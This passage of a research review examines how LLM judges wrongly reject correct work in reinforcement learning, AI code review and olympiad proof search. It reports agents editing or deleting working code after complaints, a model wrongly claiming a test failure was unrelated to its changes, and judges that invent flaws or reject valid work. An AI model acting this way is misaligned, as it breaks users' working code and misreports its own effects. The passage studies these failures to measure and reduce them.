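The researchers then use this false rejection rate in a "forward correction", which replaces each response's advantage with a weight. The weight is the false rejection rate for an accepted response and that rate minus 1 for a rejected one. With a false rejection rate of 20%, an accepted response gets +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8, so correct responses average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong responses, those average −0.7. On average, training therefore pushes the policy away from wrong responses and neither toward nor away from correct ones.

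The table shows the average scores on six mathematics tests, in per cent, for policies trained with different rewards.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
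| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered the score for three of the four policies, which seems to contradict the results in *TinyV*. The choice of training problems may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR, a dataset whose answers *TinyV* describes as easy to check. The program probably rejected few correct answers there, so TinyV had few to recover and could still do harm by accepting wrong ones.

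The forward correction gave the best average for every policy, but its estimate of the false rejection rate may not be the reason. GRPO's advantage formula cancels any rescaling of a two-valued reward. Cai and colleagues therefore had to bypass that formula, so their corrected runs also use a different update rule. In a separate test with a false rejection rate of 20%, the correction worked about equally well with estimates between 10% and 30%, as one would expect if the new update rule mattered more than the estimate.

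The correction also relies on averages, which don't help a valid method that the judge always rejects. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts method A but never method B, the false rejection rate is 50%, so method B gets a weight of −0.5 every time. Wrong answers get an average weight of −0.4, so training still discourages method B more than it discourages wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues tested errors that depend on format. Their simulated checker rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both kinds of format. With the forward correction, it reached 31.9%. Format-based false rejections had been nearly harmless to Qwen in the arithmetic experiments, so the added false acceptances may explain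 the drop.

Both papers are mainly about repairing rule-based checkers, but the results for the language-model judge are also relevant. All four policies did worse with the judge's rewards than with the program's, and Llama ended up worse than it started. It is unclear how much of this came from false rejections, because the judge could also accept wrong answers.

### Judges that write reasons and supply the reward

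In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a judge that writes reasons, and they counted its false rejections. Their method is for problems that have no answer key. The policy answers each problem 32 times, and the most common answer serves as a provisional key. A judge then reads one solution that reached this answer, reasons about it, and gives a short justification and a score from 0 to 9.

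If the score is at least 5, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, the judge examines the second most common answer in the same way. If the judge accepts neither, all 32 responses get 0.

In one run, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 problems from MATH-500, with Qwen3-4B as the judge. They used the true answers to check the rewards for all 92,160 responses, then calculated the rewards that a plain majority vote would have assigned to the same responses.

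| Reward error | Majority vote | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses that got no reward | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Wrong responses that got a reward | 11.6% | 3.1% |

The judge doubled the rate of false rejections but cut false acceptances by nearly three quarters. The policy reached 70.5%, compared with 69.6% in a run with majority voting and 70.9% in a run with the true answers. The gain over majority voting is small, but the judge improved the policy in all nine combinations of model, test and judge that the researchers tried.

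The design also makes false rejections less harmful. On 99 occasions in this run, the most common answer was correct but got no reward. The reported totals imply that the system accepted no other answer in any of these cases, so all 32 responses got 0. The policy lost a chance to learn, but training didn't push it away from the correct answer.

In another run, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on 40 competition problems, the judge denied reward to a larger share of correct responses: 16%, compared with 1% in a separate run with majority voting. Still, the policy reached 60.2%, against 49.5% with majority voting, because the judge kept so many incorrect responses from being rewarded. When trained with the true answers, the policy reached 88.2%.

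Shen, Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B as a judge before and after training it for the task. On one set of responses, training cut its false acceptance rate from 52% to 18% but raised its false rejection rate from 5% to 10%. (Both rejection figures include unreadable verdicts.) Policies trained with the two versions of the judge scored 59.2% and 59.4% on the same test. There was only one run for each judge, but the result shows that a large improvement in a judge's accuracy needn't produce a better policy.

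Nobody checked whether the flaws in the judge's justifications were real. The judge's own training rewarded accurate scores and deducted 0.1 if the justification openly contradicted the score. An invented flaw with a matching low score therefore carried no extra penalty.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using a grader that assesses each response against a list of criteria. Where possible, the grader only extracts a value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. For the other criteria, the grader writes its reasoning and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

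In this system, a response that fails any criterion marked "essential" gets a reward of 0, however well it does on the others, so a single false objection can remove its whole reward. The grader judged 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it judged every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of complete responses. Yu and colleagues measured false acceptances separately, with 1,000 deliberately bad responses, but didn't report a false rejection rate in their main results. They also left the grader's written reasoning out of its training reward. The policy's average on 15 tests still rose from 73.5% to as much as 78.2%.

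Some developers deliberately accept more false rejections. *OS-Themis* (2026), which describes a judge for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, argues that false acceptances are especially harmful in training because they reinforce wrong behaviour. Its judge therefore tends to reject borderline cases. The paper recommends this only if the judge already accepts most successful runs. The formulas for GRPO suggest that the policy should also still be failing most tasks.

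None of these runs isolates the effect of invented flaws. Shen, Li and colleagues counted false rejections but didn't check the judge's reasons for them. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues graded the judge's reasons but didn't report a false rejection rate. Perhaps no one has yet measured both in one run and tracked the effect on the policy.

### Would policies become more conventional, longer or more hedged?

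The arithmetic experiments show that a policy can drop a format or a language that a checker penalises, but those checkers applied simple fixed rules. A policy seems likely to start writing defensively when a reasoning judge invents flaws in its answers, but this is still a hypothesis.

Among the possible effects of training with these judges, the strongest case is for responses becoming more conventional. Kong et al. and Mahmud both found that judges sometimes reject valid work because of its form. If a judge consistently prefers the standard approach, GRPO will favour responses that use it. The policy could then stop using valid alternatives without becoming less accurate on ordinary problems, so measuring only accuracy would not reveal the change.

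Training could make responses longer or shorter. A judge that penalizes skipped steps encourages the policy to write them out, but each added step is also one the judge could misread. OLMo added text to avoid rejection, but its padding worked on a language detector and might not work on a judge.

*TRUER* provides only weak evidence against the idea that training with a judge makes responses longer. After training on MATH-500, the policy wrote an average of 684 tokens with the judge and 683 with majority voting. But the judge read only one solution for each answer it checked, and every response with an accepted answer got the same reward, so the policy had little to gain from changing how it wrote.

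How much a policy learns to hedge probably depends on the task. It can't do much to qualify a numerical answer, but in an essay or a medical explanation it could avoid the judge's objections by making weaker claims. A judge might also penalise vagueness, which would discourage hedging.

### An experiment that would test this

To test these hypotheses, researchers would need problems that have several valid solution methods and a reliable key or set of tests. A reasoning judge would assess the responses without seeing the key. The researchers would then train copies of the same policy with four different rewards:

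| Reward | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Key only | No errors |
| Judge, with its false acceptances removed | All the judge's false rejections |
| The same, with the false rejections shuffled | As many false rejections, but on random correct responses in the same group |
| Judge, with only the confirmed invented flaws kept | Only false rejections based on invented flaws |

The shuffled reward is the important control. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the judge rejects the two that use an unusual method. The shuffled reward also gives 0 to two of the four correct responses, but a program picks them at random, so the group's rewards have the same mean and standard deviation. If only the policy trained with the unshuffled judge stops using the unusual method, the cause must be which correct responses the judge rejects, since the number of rejections is the same.

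For the last reward, people or programs would have to check each objection to a correct response and overturn the rejections based on real gaps or taste. This run would contain fewer false rejections, so it also needs its own shuffled control. Checking every objection by hand would cost too much in a full training run, but for code, a program could run the failing input that the judge proposes.

During training, the researchers would record the policy's true accuracy, the length of its responses, how often it qualifies its claims and how many different methods it uses. They should compare the last three only among correct responses to the same problems, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard or their answer is wrong. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

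A second judge from another developer should assess the same responses without affecting the reward. If the policy learns to write more clearly, both judges should make fewer false rejections. If only the training judge makes fewer, the policy has probably adapted to that judge's particular mistakes.

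## Judges at work in code review and proof search

Outside training, a judge's objections go to a programmer, a model that edits the code, or a proof writer that can revise its argument. The harm from an invented flaw therefore depends partly on how the recipient responds.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of Codex, its coding agent. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, before anyone merges them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want comments that score highly on this formula:

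P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a true comment saves an hour, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. A comment that would save two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and a little surrounding code, so they could easily miss how a change fits with the rest of the program. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved it again. Experienced engineers rated the comments, but Trębacz (2025) said in a talk about the project that even they found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct.

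In one test, a larger reasoning budget also seemed to help. It mostly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced false alarms. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether any new objections were true.

For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance. They accept an over-sensitive reward model because its job is to catch as many mistakes as possible. The formulas for GRPO support this while the policy still fails most problems, but not once it solves most of them. They also warn, without giving data, that a model trained too hard against such a reward may become overly cautious or stylised.

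### Why the share of comments acted on isn't the share that were true

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every internal one. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests that people wrote.

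These figures are a poor measure of how many comments were true. Suppose two reviewers each write 100 comments. The first writes 50 true ones, and authors act on all 50 and on 3 false ones. The second writes 90 true ones, but its authors are busy and act on only 52 of those and 1 false one. Authors act on 53% of each reviewer's comments.

Developers sometimes leave correct comments open. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 review comments by three AI agents on GitHub. People had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The researchers then read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 of them, the developer had rejected the suggestion as incorrect, but in 114 the developer had accepted it and just not closed the thread. In another 112, the code was intentional. Only 1,056 of the 15,652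 unresolved comments received a reply, so it is unclear why most were left open.

Convenience also affects whether developers accept a comment. They accepted 75.5% of the comments that came with a ready-made edit and 64.6% of the others. Reactions aren't a much better measure of whether a comment is correct. Trębacz once spent an hour on a comment that had looked wrong before finding that it was right. *HalluJudge* (2026) compared the preferences of developers at the software company Atlassian with an automatic check of whether comments were grounded in the code, and the two agreed 67% of the time.

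The 36% figure can't be converted into a false rejection rate either, even if every comment counts as a rejection. If 40% of the pull requests were faulty and the reviewer caught 90% of those, it rejected no correct ones. If only 20% were faulty and it caught them all, it also rejected 16 of every 80 correct ones, or 20%.

### When another model responds

An edit is even weaker evidence of a real flaw when an AI agent makes it, because agents often edit code that needs no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three models had to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 runs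 and deleted the new feature in the other 5.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a setup in which one model fixed a bug, a second reviewed the fix, and a third (the "fixer") responded to the review. Imbue, which builds code review tools, tested this on 15 tasks where the first model's code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on 8 of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned logic or possible runtime errors, which Imbue describes as "real issues or potential edge cases". After the fixer responded, the code for one of the 15 tasks no longer passed.

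A review can lead to broken code even when the reviewer invents no flaw. In a case Imbue describes, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer reasonably asked for tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding. One test then failed, and Sonnet wrongly concluded that the failure was unrelated to its changes.

One failure in 15 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 30%. Scores could also only fall because of how the tasks were selected. In Imbue's wider set of runs, some fixes improved the code, and the average score didn't change significantly.

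Imbue also tested how much detail from the review to pass on. Across 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full review and 19 when it received only a summary. Opus changed 11 with the full review and 9 with the summary. In the worst example, the code passed 16 of 17 tests before the review. It still passed 16 after Sonnet changed 4 lines in response to the summary, but only 8 after Sonnet changed 113 lines in response to the full review. Sonnet, the weaker model, seems to have responded to the longer explanation by attempting a larger redesign than it could manage.

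Telling the fixer to act only when confident prevented Sonnet's worst failures, but it probably also makes the fixer skip real problems. Gloaguen and colleagues found this effect when they told agents to reproduce a bug first and leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. GPT-5.4 mini then correctly left already fixed code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But when the earlier fix was faulty, it wrongly did nothing in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%.

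*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) is the closest test of invented flaws. Simulated users complained about correct code, and four Gemini models edited it after 56% to 80% of the complaints. Most of these edits did no damage. The two models with both edit and breakage rates broke working code after 5% and 8% of complaints. Agents that wrote down their checks before reading the complaint made unnecessary edits only 23% to 50% of the time. In a separate test on finished reports, writing the same record after reading the complaint helped much less. The complaints were mostly brief and named no failing case, so a judge's detailed but false objection might be harder to resist.

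### Proof search and the five clean checks

In proof search, a model writes many attempts at a proof and a judge decides which to keep. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes such a system, built for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The system solved five of that year's six problems with each of three models.

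The same model writes and judges each proof. As judge, it lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, and an optional second pass deletes any that aren't real. The model then revises the proof. If it disagrees with an objection, it is encouraged to reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row.

Huang and Yang had the impression that the judge seldom missed a critical error but sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would consider gaps, though they didn't measure its error rates. In their system, reporting such a gap leads to an extra revision, which may make the proof clearer.

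Requiring several clean checks protects against missed errors. If a judge misses a fatal error half the time, a flawed proof passes five independent checks only 3% of the time. But a correct proof also has to pass every check, so the risk of an invented flaw grows with each one, as it does over the course of one long analysis. If the judge invents a flaw in 10% of checks, a correct proof passes five independent checks 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The table gives this chance for two rates of invention, and for a judge whose errors are not independent. The last row matches the 64 checks per proof in DeepSeekMath-V2's most thorough search.

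| Clean checks required | Invents a flaw in 10% of checks | Invents a flaw in 1% of checks | Always rejects the same 10% of correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 90% |
| 16 | 19% | 85% | 90% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 53% | 90% |

The judges in the second and last columns both wrongly reject 10% of correct proofs on a single check. If a judge's errors are independent across checks, almost no correct proof passes all 64. If it always rejects the same 10%, the other 90% pass every time. Repeated errors therefore make a strict rule reject fewer correct proofs, but they also make it less useful for catching flawed ones, because a judge that always misses a particular flaw will miss it in all 64 checks.

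### A measured example

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one above the gold threshold. Two versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgements.

The researchers later tested this rule and two looser ones on 300 proofs. For comparison, the third column below gives the calculated false rejection rate if each judgement had independently faulted 10% of the correct proofs.

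| Clean judgements required | False rejections | False rejections if independent | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 81.3% | 81.5% | 1.1% |
| 14 of 16 | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| 12 of 16 | 30.9% | 1.7% | 25.4% |

Independent errors would explain the first row almost perfectly, but not the others. Under the loosest rule, a correct proof fails only if at least 5 of its 16 judgements are negative. That would be rare if errors were independent, but it happened to nearly a third of the correct proofs, so the objections must have been concentrated on particular proofs.

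Missed errors also clustered in particular proofs. Two flawed proofs got full marks in every judgement, including eight more by a third version of the model. One had only a minor slip, but the other reached a wrong answer, which a counterexample refutes.

The 81.3% figure needs some caution because the sample favoured difficult proofs with high scores, and a jury of three other models decided which were correct. At the olympiad, both the system's judges and this jury gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each. Some of the apparent false rejections may therefore be flawed proofs that the jury wrongly passed.

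Moshkov and colleagues accept so many false rejections because in their system a false rejection "only delays". A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it, or submit it if it finds nothing better. The search found no acceptable proof for five of 30 problems, but the best rejected proofs for those five still earned 21 of a possible 35 points from the jury.

Code reviewers can be just as consistent. When Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 patches a second time at high effort, every verdict matched the first. But with only 20 patches, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%.

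### Rejections nobody can settle

Official graders eventually mark contest proofs, but an open problem has no reference solution, and it can be hard to tell whether a rejection even contains an objection. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) reports a proof search on an unsolved question about error-correcting codes, in which three models had to approve a proof unanimously. The system rejected all 12 attempts that reached the models, but in 10 of those cases one model had returned an error or an unreadable reply, which the system recorded as a rejection. The rejection count alone would therefore have made a software fault look like strict judging.

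In three cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. No expert checked these attempts, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4 found real errors. The system also extracted statements from the judges' criticisms and stored them as established results. These made up 24 of the 93 lemmas it added. Later proof writers could look them up without learning that they came from a criticism, so a flaw that a judge invented could reach them as an established result.

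A person who knows the field can separate valid objections from false ones. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex try to refute them. Codex made three objections that held up, including a counterexample to one claim and a proof that another was impossible. It also produced "a substantial fraction of false positives", typically by treating a standard convention as an error, demanding needless generality or making too much of a degenerate case. Kong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a judge expected a standard family of sets to be built from open intervals and rejected a valid proof that used closed ones.

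Koren says that a real catch comes with a concrete counterexample or identifies a specific step that doesn't follow, and advises still checking the algebra oneself. That check is essential because the judges in Elasky and colleagues' debates made up failing inputs. Koren worked on a single problem, doesn't count the false objections, and warns that the paper's mathematics is unverified.

Missed errors are easier to notice in working systems than invented ones. If a reviewer passes a bug, someone may have to fix it later, and if a judge passes a bad proof, the graders take off marks. But when a judge rejects correct work, the author often changes it or the system discards it, and nobody learns that it was right. Estimating the false rejection rate would require checking the correctness of a random sample of all responses, including those that drew no objection, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
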